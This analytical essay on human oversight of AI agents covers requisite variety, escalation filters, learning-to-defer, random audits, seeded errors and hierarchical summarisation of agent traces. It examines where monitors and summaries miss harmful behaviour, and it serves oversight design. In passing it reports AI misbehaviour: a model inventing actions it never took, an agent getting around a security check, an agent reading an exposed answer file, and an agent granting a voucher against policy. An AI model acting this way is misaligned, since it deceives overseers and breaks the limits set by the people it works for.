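*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It lists four requirements for control: satisfying the law of requisite variety, being able to keep setting and changing goals, having parts whose goals fit together, and having a working loop of observation, decision and action.

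Chin and colleagues argue that the law of requisite variety applies to a system's effective variety, which is what it will do, rather than its intrinsic variety, which is what it can do. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but the house will get cold if its owner has set it never to run at full power. A military commander may have enough troops but be unable to move them to the right place in time.

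A reviewer's screen and job description may allow actions that the reviewer doesn't take on a busy afternoon. For example, a reviewer may have the authority to stop an agent but never use it because the manager expects an empty queue by five o'clock. A count of the reviewer's options would include the stop button, even though the reviewer never uses it to change what the agent does.

Chin and colleagues also describe systems that act too slowly or too rarely. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a day may miss a cold night. A security guard who passes an entrance every three minutes may leave an intruder two and a half minutes to force it. Janssen similarly applies the law to occasional audits, arguing that an audit happens once while agents keep choosing new courses of action, so audits can't be the only form of oversight. Janssen calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic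 proof".

How often someone needs to audit an agent depends on how much damage it can do between audits. Weekly checks would have revealed the office vending machine's losses long before the month was over, but they would be useless against an agent that can delete a database in a second. To choose an interval, the firm has to estimate this damage, and the law of requisite variety gives no way to do so.

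In another example from Chin and colleagues, an organisation can easily answer one freedom of information request but can't answer a thousand by the legal deadline. They call this a combinatorial explosion, but the requests don't have to combine to cause the problem. The organisation can send the same reply to everyone if all thousand ask for the same document. If they ask for different documents, the difficulty is mostly that too much work has arrived at once, which the queueing model already describes.

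In a version of Ashby's law that includes time, a regulator can't remove more disturbance than it could transmit as information. In one exercise, the crew on a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of 50 rudder positions every second, which is about 6.3 bits a second in total. Experience shows that these controls are normally enough, so the disturbance from gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten the ship must normally be no more than 6.3 bits a second.

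The law is therefore partly about rates, but bits per second don't measure attention. A reviewer with three buttons who carefully checks 15 items an hour can send at most 24 bits an hour. Rushing through 40 items raises the maximum to 63 bits, even though each check is worse. The maximum depends on how many answers the reviewer could give, which can be high even when the reviewer is tired.

### Reducing variety and adding responses

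The British management theorist Stafford Beer used Ashby's work to design organisations. Managers can't respond separately to everything their staff do, and Beer described two ways to deal with this. Attenuation reduces the variety that reaches the manager, for example by filtering, grouping or summarising. Amplification increases the variety of the manager's responses, for example with more staff, better tools or wider authority.

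The hypothetical payments firm could attenuate the variety its reviewers face by letting agents pay only accounts on an approved list, so reviewers would no longer see requests to pay unknown ones. It could also amplify the reviewers' own variety by letting them pause all refunds from one agent, which would give them a response to a suspicious series of refunds as well as to a single bad one.

Attenuation can do harm when it hides a difference that matters. Suppose the clerk with the 12 bookkeeping errors now has 12 different corrections, enough to put every account right, but software sorts the errors into three groups of four and shows the clerk only the group. The clerk has to use the same correction for all four errors in a group. Because different errors give different outcomes under the same correction, at least four outcomes remain, the same minimum as if the clerk could see every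 error but had only three corrections. Grouping would do no harm if all four errors in each group needed the same correction.

Beer gave the example of a hospital patient with a fever, whom the staff need to isolate at once. The fever would barely change the average temperature of all the patients, so a record of averages would not reveal it. A summary of many agents' work can hide a single dangerous action in the same way. Beer also proposed an "algedonic channel", which takes a serious warning directly to the person in charge. This guards against attenuation, because the usual layers of management might otherwise filter out or soften the warning.

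Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, draw on Beer and Ashby to argue that the law shows that unaided human oversight "fails structurally", a much stronger claim than Janssen's. They propose testing whether the variety of an organisation's human overseers, multiplied by the gain from tools and other amplification, at least equals the peak variety of its agents' behaviour. They present this as a better standard than a general promise of human oversight because an organisation could fail it.

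The practical advice is sensible, since reviewers of many agents will often need tools. But the test requires someone to count the agents' behaviours, and the count depends on how finely that person describes them, so an organisation could pass or fail the same team by changing the description. No team could pass if each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of a 100-word email counts as a separate behaviour, but a single reviewer with two buttons has enough responses if the only categories are fit to send and unfit to send.

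A better method is to start with the outcomes the organisation cares about and count the situations that need different responses. This gives a much smaller number, which people can debate using examples. This approach also shows why the law can't establish that unaided reviewers fail in general. Someone first has to show, for a particular job, that the situations needing different responses outnumber either the responses reviewers can make or the situations they can tell apart.

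### What the law adds to the queueing account

Under queueing theory, a firm with enough reviewers has no problem, even if they all approve the €95 refunds. Requisite variety depends instead on whether anyone can recognise the situation and has a response that fits it.

According to Janssen, overseers can control a condition only if they can measure it, receive the measurement, have a rule for deciding what to do, and have the power to do it. A firm can check each of these requirements. For the refunds, the firm would have to count those near the limit, send the count to a manager, set a number that calls for action, and let the manager change the agent's instructions. If any of these is missing, the firm can't control the pattern, however many reviewers it employs.

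The law also helps show what an organisation gives up. Ashby writes that when a regulator's capacity is too small, one can lower the standard for an acceptable outcome, increase the capacity, or discover a constraint that makes the disturbances less varied than they seemed. If none of these is possible, some things will go uncontrolled and the regulator can only choose which. An ecologist with limited means might decide to control outbreaks of a disease rather than its gradual spread. A firm that rushes through its review queue also leaves some things uncontrolled, but usually nobody has chosen which.

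The law can't predict how well people will review. Ashby says it "owes nothing to experiment". It is a fact about how one can arrange outcomes in a table, as certain as the fact that 12 objects can't fit into three boxes that hold three each. It takes experiments to find out what goes into the table, such as which faults a reviewer can recognise and what happens after each response. None of the recent papers that apply the law to overseeing agents fills in such a table for a real team.

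Even a complete table wouldn't show how long a proper check takes, how many reviewers a firm needs or what share of bad items they will catch. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could all refuse the dangerous command, and if they could also recognise it, they had all the variety they needed. Most of them still approved it. One could say they had too little effective variety, but only after seeing what they did.

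## What do escalation figures show, and what can they hide?

A firm whose reviewers can't examine everything can let software approve most items and send people only the rest. Escalation means passing an item from an agent or an automatic filter to a person, or from one person to a more senior one. Managers usually judge the arrangement by figures such as how many items the filter escalated, how long those items waited and how many the reviewers rejected. These figures all leave out items that nobody escalated.

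### How an item reaches a person

The simplest escalation method is a fixed rule. At the hypothetical payments firm, every refund of €100 or more goes to a manager, however confident the agent is. This rule is easy to understand and check, but it covers only the cases its author thought of, and the €95 refunds were just below the threshold.

Software can give each item a risk score, which estimates how likely the item is to be bad or how much damage it could do, and escalate items that score above a threshold. Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automatic policy and send people any action that is high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, or in which the system has low confidence. Because the threshold is a setting, a manager can change it in seconds without the reviewers knowing.

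If the filter is a language model, how much it checks may depend on its instructions. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that reviewed drafts containing company figures and could look up the correct ones. When its prompt gave an error rate of 2%, the model looked up nothing in about three-quarters of cases. Only one model was tested, but a firm that tells its filter to expect few errors should find out whether the filter still checks anything.

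An agent can also ask for help, but this doesn't catch cases where it is confidently wrong. Finally, a reviewer can refer an item upwards, for example to a lawyer when a contract is unclear. This depends on reviewers recognising what they don't know and on how their manager reacts. A reviewer who gets a complaint each time a referral delays a payment will soon refer fewer items.

"Escalation rate" can mean the share of agents' items that reach a person, or the share of reviewed items that reviewers refer to someone more senior. The first can fall while the second rises, because if a filter passes on fewer but harder items, reviewers may refer a larger share of them. I use the term here in the first sense.

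### Software that learns when to ask

Researchers who study "learning to defer" try to build software that learns which cases it can decide and which it should pass to an expert. Much of this work assumes a fixed penalty for asking the expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue, so each question sent to the expert delays others.

In their main experiments, a language model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. The system then either accepts the most common answer or defers the question to the expert. It should defer when the chance that the answer is right falls below

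threshold = 1 − (cost of one more deferral ÷ cost of a wrong answer).

Each deferral takes the expert's time and adds to waiting time. Suppose the penalty is 2 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for using the expert's time. If the expert always answers at once, the system should defer when its confidence is below 1 − 0.25/2, or 87.5%. A queue raises the penalty for each deferral and lowers this threshold, so the system defers less often when the expert is busy, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

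Saketos and colleagues used these costs, plus a penalty for waiting, in a simulation of 50,000 rounds. When the expert could answer every question immediately, 99% of the final answers were right. When the expert had only a one-in-five chance of finishing a waiting question in each round, 77% were right, compared with 68% for the model without any expert, and the average threshold had fallen to about 27%. Yet the queue averaged less than one question at every speed they tried. A manager who looked only at the queue would not have seen that the expert had slowed down so much or that the answers had got worse.

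The simulated experts never make mistakes, so all the lost accuracy comes from questions they never saw. The system was also close to the best possible policy for the costs the researchers chose. A firm might reasonably accept 77% accuracy if waiting is expensive enough, but it would have to know that it was giving up accuracy to reduce waiting.

The system also has to learn how reliable the model is at each level of confidence, but it gets feedback on an answer only if it sends the question to an expert. A simple version of the software estimated reliability from the average of past results. If the model happened to do well early on at some level of confidence, the software stopped sending those questions to the expert, so it got no more feedback on them and never corrected its estimate. In 100 runs on one set of maths problems, it sent between 15% and 31% of questions to the expert. Counting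 a wrong answer as a penalty of 1, its total penalty exceeded that of a system that was given the model's reliability from the start by between 11 and 10,658. The runs that sent fewer questions to the expert generally did worse. The researchers' own method avoids this problem by assuming the lowest plausible reliability until it has enough evidence.

A model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. On medical exam questions, the larger of the two models in the main experiments was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its answers agreed, and the smaller one 68%. Both are small by current standards, so a stronger model may do better, but a firm would need to test that on its own work.

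Another simplification is to assume that the expert is as good at the end of the day as at the start. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who improve briefly as they warm up and then get worse with each item. Its system counts the items the person has handled and sends fewer once the person is tired. Each method's score is its average accuracy over every possible split of the work between the AI and the person. On a standard set of photographs, the fatigue-aware system scored 74.0 and the best alternative scored 71.0. On three other sets of images, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

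The benefit depends on whether real reviewers tire in this way. Zhang and colleagues compare their curves with an older study of radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. But they assume that every item is equally tiring, and experiments on vigilance have produced conflicting results on how much people's performance declines when an item stays on the screen. To use either system, the firm would need to know how many errors its own reviewers catch, which its escalation figures don't measure.

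### Two filters for the payments firm

Without a filter, the firm's reviewers have 3 minutes for each of the day's 1,920 items. On the earlier assumption about catch rates, they catch 70% of the bad ones. With fewer items, they would take the full 4 minutes and catch 80%. Suppose the firm can choose between a broad filter, which escalates half of all items, including 95% of the bad ones, and a narrow filter, which escalates a fifth of all items, including 70% of the bad ones. Software approves the items that aren't escalated.

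| | No filter | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed a day | 1,920 | 960 | 384 |
| Utilisation | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Bad items among those reviewed | 0.50% | 0.95% | 1.75% |
| Override rate | 0.35% | 0.76% | 1.40% |
| Share of all bad items caught | 70% | 76% | 56% |
| Bad items missed a day | 2.9 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

With the broad filter, reviewers catch 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of bad items, more than with no filter. With the narrow one, they catch only 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%, although it looks best on each of the first four rows. Under the narrow filter, reviewers have plenty of time, rarely waste it on sound items, and reject four times as large a share as they did without a filter. They also catch 80% of the bad items they see. Of the 4.2 bad items that get through each day, reviewers see but miss 1.3, and the other 2.9 never reach them.

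Even reviewers who never made a mistake could catch only the 70% of bad items that the narrow filter escalates, which is no more than reviewers caught when they rushed through everything. If reviewers are 80% accurate, a filter has to escalate more than 87.5% (0.70/0.80) of the bad items to do better than that.

The narrow filter might still be sensible. It takes up about 26 of the team's 96 daily working hours, leaving 70 for other work. Whether that is worth an additional 1.3 missed items a day depends on how much harm a missed item does. But we can fill in the last two rows of the table only because the example specifies how many items are bad. A real firm would have the first, second and fourth rows, plus a rough idea of the third.

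### Six indicators and what might explain them

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations track six indicators of reviewers' workload, and set a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. A change in any of the six can have a harmless or a worrying explanation:

| Indicator | Change | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue age (how long items have been waiting) | Falls | Agents produce less, or the firm has hired reviewers | The filter escalates fewer bad items, or reviewers hurry |
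| Approvals per hour | Rises | More items are simple and alike | Reviewers approve without opening documents |
| Dwell time | Falls | Reviewers have better tools or smaller items | Reviewers skip checks |
| Escalation rate | Falls | Agents make fewer doubtful requests | Someone has raised the threshold, or agents sound more confident |
| Override rate | Falls | Agents make fewer mistakes | Reviewers miss more, or have stopped rejecting things |
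| Seeded-error detection | Rises | Reviewers have become better at finding faults | Reviewers have learned to recognise the seeded items |

A rise in the override rate is as hard to interpret as a fall. The rate fell when the firm's load doubled and reviewers hurried. It rises from 0.76% to 1.40% if the firm replaces its broad filter with the narrow one. In both cases, the reviewers and filter together miss more bad items.

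Escalation figures are easier to interpret alongside other indicators. If the queue gets shorter while the agents' output, the number of reviewers and dwell time stay the same, the most likely cause is that the filter is escalating less. If approvals per hour rise and dwell time falls, the firm can compare dwell times for items of the same kind and size. A reviewer who now takes 20 seconds over a simple refund may have learned where to look, but nobody can read a new 12-page contract in that time.

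Average dwell time can hide rushed approvals. A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each of 90 refunds and 38 minutes on each of 10 contracts averages about 4 minutes per item, which is what the firm expects. The share of approvals that took less than 10 or 20 seconds is more informative, but it would stop being so if managers made it a target, since reviewers can leave a window open while they do something else.

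Queue age also covers only part of the delay before someone stops an agent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides that delay into the time until an automatic monitor flags the agent's behaviour, the time until a person looks at the flag, and the time until someone fixes the problem. It describes an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person started to review it 3 minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Queue age would include only the 3 minutes before the review started, so it would look excellent despite the 2.5 hours that followed.

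### Fitting the threshold to the staff

Suppose the firm uses the broad filter, and its agents then double their output to 480 items an hour. The filter now escalates 240 items an hour, but the reviewers can properly check only 180. The manager raises the threshold until the queue disappears, which turns the broad filter into the narrow one. The filter then escalates 96 items an hour, and utilisation is 0.53, lower than the 0.67 before the agents' output doubled.

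The number of bad items that get through rises from 2.3 to 8.4 a day. If the manager had left the threshold alone and told the reviewers to hurry, they would have had 3 minutes per item and let through 6.4 bad items a day. On these numbers that would have been the better choice, but it would have looked worse, because dwell time would have dropped and the reviewers would have complained. With the higher threshold, the reviewers have enough time, and the firm's figures contain no sign that it needs more reviewers or fewer agents.

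This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Every threshold depends partly on the number of staff, and the learning-to-defer research shows that lowering standards somewhat when a queue builds up can be the right response. The mistake is to set the threshold by the number of staff and then treat the short queue as evidence that the firm has enough staff. To avoid this, the firm can keep calculating how many items the old threshold would have escalated. Here that would be 240 an hour, or 1.33 times what the team can check, and the manager would see that ratio on the same screen as the official 0.53.

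AI companies face the same problem on a much larger scale. Pistillo and colleagues take their figures from the companies' voluntary disclosures. Monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, which is one or two in every thousand. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people review about 50. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding agents' runs reach a person.

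Pistillo and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the companies are handing review over to AI. The figures support that, but they don't measure how much harmful behaviour gets through. Reviewing 50 flags a week may be enough if nearly all of the 100,000 are false alarms and the filter finds the real ones, but the number would be the same if people only had time for 50. Someone would have to read a random sample of the other 99,950 to find out what the filter misses. Anthropic has said that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps".

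The paper also considers a surge of 5,000 flags from one incident, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 reviews a week. The paper accepts that the company would presumably assign more people in an emergency. The company might also let AI agents resolve more of the flags themselves, and the queue would again be short. The paper therefore proposes that companies separately report the flags that AI agents resolve without human review.

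### Auditing what nobody escalated

The direct way to find out what a filter misses is to have people check a random sample of the items it didn't escalate. Under the narrow filter, at the original 240 items an hour, software approves 1,536 items a day without review, and about 2.9 of them are bad. The chance that any one of them is bad is 0.19%, so the chance that an audit of 100 finds at least one is

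1 − (1 − 0.0019)^100 ≈ 17%.

Most audits therefore find nothing, even though the filter misses nearly three bad items every day. If the firm audits 100 items a day for 20 days, the chance of finding at least one missed item rises to 98%. But after a week or two of clean audits, the manager may decide that they are a waste of time.

These probabilities assume that auditors catch every bad item they check. If they catch 80%, as reviewers do, the chance over 20 days is 95%. At 4 minutes per item, each day's audit takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, which the firm can easily spare from the 70 hours that the narrow filter frees.

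A month of audits is more reliable for detecting a problem than for measuring its size. If the auditors find 4 bad items out of 2,000, the best estimate is that the filter misses 3.1 a day, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.9. If they find none, the firm can be 95% confident that the filter misses no more than about 2.3 a day.

The firm can improve its odds by concentrating on items that scored just below the threshold. If half of the missed bad items were among the 200 highest-scoring unescalated ones, auditing 100 of those would give it about a 50% chance of finding one on any given day. But it should also check some items with very low scores, because those include the filter's confident mistakes. The results also give the filter feedback it would otherwise never get on items it didn't escalate. The simple software in the study by Saketos and colleagues lacked such feedback.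 These audits still won't reveal the €95 refunds, which were all within the rules.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Audits depend on real errors, which are rare, so seeded errors give results sooner. Reid and colleagues suggest using invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of near misses. For past cases, they would first give people plenty of time to establish the right answer, then compare it with what reviewers catch under their normal load. The firm also has to make sure no seeded payment goes through if a reviewer approves it.

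Suppose the firm plants 50 errors in a month and the reviewers catch 35. That is a catch rate of 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. The interval includes both the 80% rate for 4-minute reviews and the 70% rate for 3-minute reviews, so the firm can't tell from this test whether reviewers are hurrying. To measure the rate to within about five percentage points, it would need to plant about 320 errors. That is 16 a day over 20 working days, more than the 9.6 real bad items the agents produce a day.

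So much seeding would make bad items less rare, so reviewers would probably catch more of the real ones. They would probably also reject more sound items, since people raise more false alarms when targets are common, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. This might benefit the firm, but the measured catch rate would apply only while the seeding continued.

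The result also depends on where the firm plants the errors. Putting them straight into the reviewers' queue measures only the reviewers, who catch 80% under the narrow filter. To measure the whole process, which catches 56%, the firm has to put them among the agents' outputs, before the filter. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies measure the whole process, as the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures in real agent runs to test automatic reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published equivalent for the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tested people who were using a coding agent, rather than people reviewing flagged outputs.

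Other industries already do this. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the inspectors know but the laboratory doesn't, and the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto the X-rays that airport screeners examine.

Airports' experience shows that seeded errors are hard to make realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 projected threat images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for bags and suitcases. Screeners at the airport normally detected 88% of the projected threats.

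Screeners may have achieved some of that 88% by spotting a fake rather than a weapon. The ratings don't measure how often this happened, and they may exaggerate the problem, since the screeners had an hour's introduction to the possible flaws and could take their time over each image. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. The airport also uses the hit rate to decide who needs more training, so it matters whether some screeners are better than others at recognising fakes.

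A payments firm could easily make similar mistakes. If every seeded invoice comes from an unfamiliar supplier, reviewers will soon learn to reject those and may look less carefully at familiar names. Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded tests to overstate real detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Seeded errors may also be unlike the errors agents make. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may differ, but plausibly they too find a wrong number more easily than a missing one. Someone making up errors for a test will tend to think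 of wrong account numbers and duplicate invoices, and may not think of omissions, such as an agent failing to mention that it never checked the purchase order. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and the firm will have the same difficulty with its own seeded errors.

Real mistakes that the firm discovered later make better seeds than invented ones, although they leave out any mistakes it has never discovered. Even unrealistic seeds can reveal a change in how well reviewers catch errors, if the seeds stay equally difficult. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50 on quiet days and 30 out of 50 similar ones on busy days, the difference is just large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. That is good evidence that workload is affecting review, even if neither figure matches the share of real errors that reviewers catch.

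## What do summaries of agent behaviour reveal, and what do they leave out?

Audits and seeded errors test single items, so a firm that wants to find a pattern like the €95 refunds has to look across many agents' traces. Nobody can read them all, since one trace can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. A manager has to work from summaries, and what they reveal depends on how they were made.

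### The agent's report, a model's summary and a count

Suppose an agent has paid a supplier's invoice. The agent may report that it verified the bank details and paid the invoice. The firm can also have another model summarise the trace, and that summary may show that the agent never opened the supplier's record. Or the firm can use ordinary software to count from the logs how many payments agents made without looking up the supplier.

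The agent's report comes from the same model that did the work, so a misunderstanding that led to a wrong payment will probably appear in the report too. A separate model can write the summary from the record of what happened, although it can misread the record or leave something out. A count needs no interpretation once it is defined, so anyone who repeats it will get the same number. But it covers only events that the software logs and someone thought to count.

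A percentage on a dashboard may look like a count of events but be a count of agents' claims. If a dashboard lists 99% of payments as having verified bank details, that figure could come from lookups in the log or only from what the agents wrote in their reports.

There are good reasons to doubt what agents say about their own reasoning and actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an agent's written reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* lists an investigation of how OpenAI's o3 made up actions it had never taken. This is the same model that invented the 93-person contact list. It dates from 2025, so this is weak evidence about how often current agents do the same.

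Agents can also be open about what they did wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that got around a security check and said so plainly in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

An agent's report is worth reading, but one that mentions no problems is weak evidence that there were none. Suppose one payment in 200 is bad and the agent reports half of its bad payments. When it reports no problem with a payment, the chance that the payment is bad falls from 0.5% to 0.25%. If the agent reports only a tenth of its bad payments, the chance is still 0.45%.

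### How hierarchical summarising works

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, explain why this was hard to monitor. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Software that scores each request separately can't tell the two apart. Anthropic's solution, which it described in 2025, has several steps:

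1. A model summarises each interaction. The original may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary has a few hundred, and covers the user's intent and any effects in the real world.
2. The system groups the summaries, usually by user.
3. A model reads up to several hundred summaries together and writes a report on the kinds of activity and their possible harms, with references to typical interactions.
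4. The model also assigns a level of harm, which determines what people should review.
5. A person reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, they open the interactions it refers to and a random sample of others.

Suppose a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 1,500 hours. Reading the 300 summaries would take about four and a half hours, and reading the final report would take a few minutes.

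How the system groups the summaries determines which patterns can appear. If the payments firm grouped them by customer, the 400 refunds of about €95 would end up in nearly 400 groups, and every report would look normal. Grouping by agent or by type of request would put many of the refunds together. Anthropic has another system, Clio, that groups similar interactions from many users.

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the research organisation Transluce that groups traces by meaning. A user asks a question, such as whether the agent did anything irrelevant to its task. A model searches the traces and briefly explains how each match fits the question. A large model then proposes groups for these explanations, and a smaller one assigns each explanation to a group. Finally, the software adjusts the groups to minimise overlap and cover as many explanations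 as possible.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a search-and-cluster method in which a model evaluates each trace separately before another step groups the results. The grouping step can't recover details that the evaluation leaves out. For example, if each refund summary reads "partial refund for late delivery" without the amount, the final report can't mention that the amounts are all just under €100, however good the model that writes it. To avoid this, the firm could have ordinary software copy the amount and the approval limit from the log into every summary.

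A reader may also have trouble tracing the final report back to the original records. Transluce warns users that each step in Docent can cite only what it received directly. A step that receives only group summaries can cite those summaries but not the traces beneath them, so the reader has to follow the citations down one level at a time. Users can also query the run data directly, for example for the average score by model, and check a claim about "most runs" against an actual count.

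### Problems that no single trace reveals

Meng and colleagues used Docent on InterCode, a set of beginners' hacking exercises. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had solved 68.6% of them. When Docent grouped the reasons for failure, many involved tools that were missing from the agent's test computer. The researchers installed the tools and turned on network access, and the score rose to 78%, so the first score had not measured the model's skill alone. Someone who read a single failed run might have noticed a missing tool, but would not have learned that missing tools were a common cause of failure.

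A Docent search for "unintended shortcuts" in a harder set of exercises found a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had read the answer from a file left exposed by mistake. Without that answer, the agent failed all ten further attempts. A search of simulated airline customer service found two cases in which Claude gave a customer a $100 voucher against company policy, which allowed one only if the customer complained and asked for compensation. In one case, Claude offered the voucher out of sympathy because the customer's wife had died.

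Counting events in a log requires knowing what to count, but nobody had to specify the missing tools or the vouchers in advance. Anthropic's monitoring likewise flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically cover them. The developers of these systems chose which findings to publish, so the examples show what summaries can reveal but not how often they miss something similar.

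### Sixty refunds instead of twenty

The payments firm could have found its refund problem with a daily count, without a language model. It used to pay about two refunds a day of between €90 and €99, and its agents now pay about 20, so a manager checking the count would have noticed almost at once. But if the firm starts counting only after the change, 20 a day will look normal, and the count will reveal only later changes.

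Suppose that one day there are 60. A simple way to judge whether this is chance is the Poisson model, which assumes that refunds occur independently of each other at a constant average rate. The variance of the daily count then equals its average, so the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5. The distance from normal is

(60 − 20)/√20 ≈ 8.9 standard deviations.

Under this model, the chance of 60 or more such refunds in a day is less than one in a trillion, but each of the 60 would still pass review.

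Real counts vary more than the Poisson model allows. If a courier loses a van full of parcels, dozens of customers complain on the same day. Complaints may also rise after Christmas. If all the refund agents run on the same model with the same instructions, one small change affects them all at once. When the underlying rate varies from day to day,

variance of the count = average rate + variance of the rate.

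If the rate has a standard deviation of 10 around its average of 20, the count has a standard deviation of √120, or about 11. A count of 60 is then only 3.7 standard deviations above average. If the rate has a standard deviation of 20, a count of 60 is less than two standard deviations above average, which would happen fairly often. The firm should therefore estimate the variation from its own past counts, preferably for the same weekday and season.

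Slow growth is harder to detect. If these refunds increased by 9% a week, they would go from 2 a day to 20 in about six months, but each week's increase would be smaller than the ordinary variation between weeks. A manager who compared each week with the previous one would probably see nothing unusual. A manager who compared the current month with the same month last year would easily see the change.

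More counts also mean more false alarms. If a firm tracks 1,000 daily counts and investigates any that rises at least three standard deviations above its average, it will get about one false alarm a day, even if every count follows a normal distribution.

A count also leaves out the cause, so the manager can't tell from the number 60 whether a courier lost some parcels or the agents became too generous. Written summaries help here. If 50 of the 60 complaints mention the same courier, the manager can open a few of the original requests and call the courier to check.

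### Small groups and averages

Suppose a daily report lists only the kinds of activity that make up at least 1% of the firm's 1,920 items, or at least 20 items each. The 9.6 bad items are 0.5% of the total, so the report would omit them even if the software recognised them all and put them in one group. If they fell into ten kinds, each kind would have about one item a day, and a report that listed every group of that size could be as long as the list of items itself.

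A group's size is a poor guide to whether a manager needs to see it. One payment to a stranger's account matters more than 300 correct refunds, so a report should rank groups by how much damage they could do. Anthropic's harm levels can be used for this ranking, provided the model detects the harm.

Averages can hide a small group in the same way, as Beer's example of the hospital patient with a fever suggests. Suppose one of the firm's 40 agents gets 10% of its items wrong, while each of the others gets about 0.26% wrong. The average is still 0.5%, the same as if all the agents were equally reliable. Yet that agent, which handles 48 items a day, produces half of the bad items, so the firm could remove half of them by turning it off.

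A breakdown by agent would reveal the problem at once. But the errors might be concentrated in one currency, one supplier's invoices or payments made after midnight, and each of these patterns needs a different breakdown. This is another reason to keep the original records after producing the report.

### How accurate are the summaries?

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge whether the interaction was harmful. The summaries came from a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may well do better.

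However, these percentages don't show how well the summaries work on the cases that matter most. If a model summarised every good item perfectly but always left out what was wrong with the bad ones, 99.5% of its summaries would be complete, but they would be useless for finding bad items. This could happen if, for example, an agent mistakes one supplier for another, because a model that reads the agent's explanation in the trace may repeat the mistake. The firm could measure the problem by seeding errors and counting how many of the summaries mention them.

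Sumers and colleagues found it harder to check the reports on a user's overall activity, because these contain broader inferences. Reviewers opened the underlying interactions when they agreed that a report suggested a violation. They considered the reports highly reliable. But this procedure mainly tests the reports that suggest a violation. If a report wrongly described a click farm as website testing, the reviewer would have had no reason to look further. The team also measured how well the harm levels matched human judgement, but did not publish the figures.

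Meng and colleagues acknowledged that Docent's summaries "often contain false positives" and planned to add automatic checks. Some disagreements with a summary may come from unclear definitions rather than from the model. The Transluce speaker in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* notes that even people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. A payments firm that asked a model to find "overgenerous" refunds would have the same difficulty, and would do better to ask for refunds given to customers who never asked for money.

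Summaries of scientific papers provide more systematic evidence of overgeneralisation. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made the findings sound broader than they were, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though developers have since replaced all the models tested.

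These rates are for scientific papers and may not carry over to agent traces, but the same kind of mistake would be easy to make. For example, if an agent checks the bank details for 45 out of 48 payments, the summary might read "the agent checks bank details before paying". A manager would probably accept that sentence, although the three unchecked payments are the ones someone needs to examine. Counting the payments in the log that have no check would reveal them.

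Anyone who relies on model-written summaries therefore needs to test them repeatedly. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes guidance that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to write with the UK AI Security Institute and others. The guidance recommends preparing the log data, building an automated search, and then repeatedly checking and revising the search. CAISI had used such tools to find cases where models cheated on its tests.

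### Watching a sequence of actions

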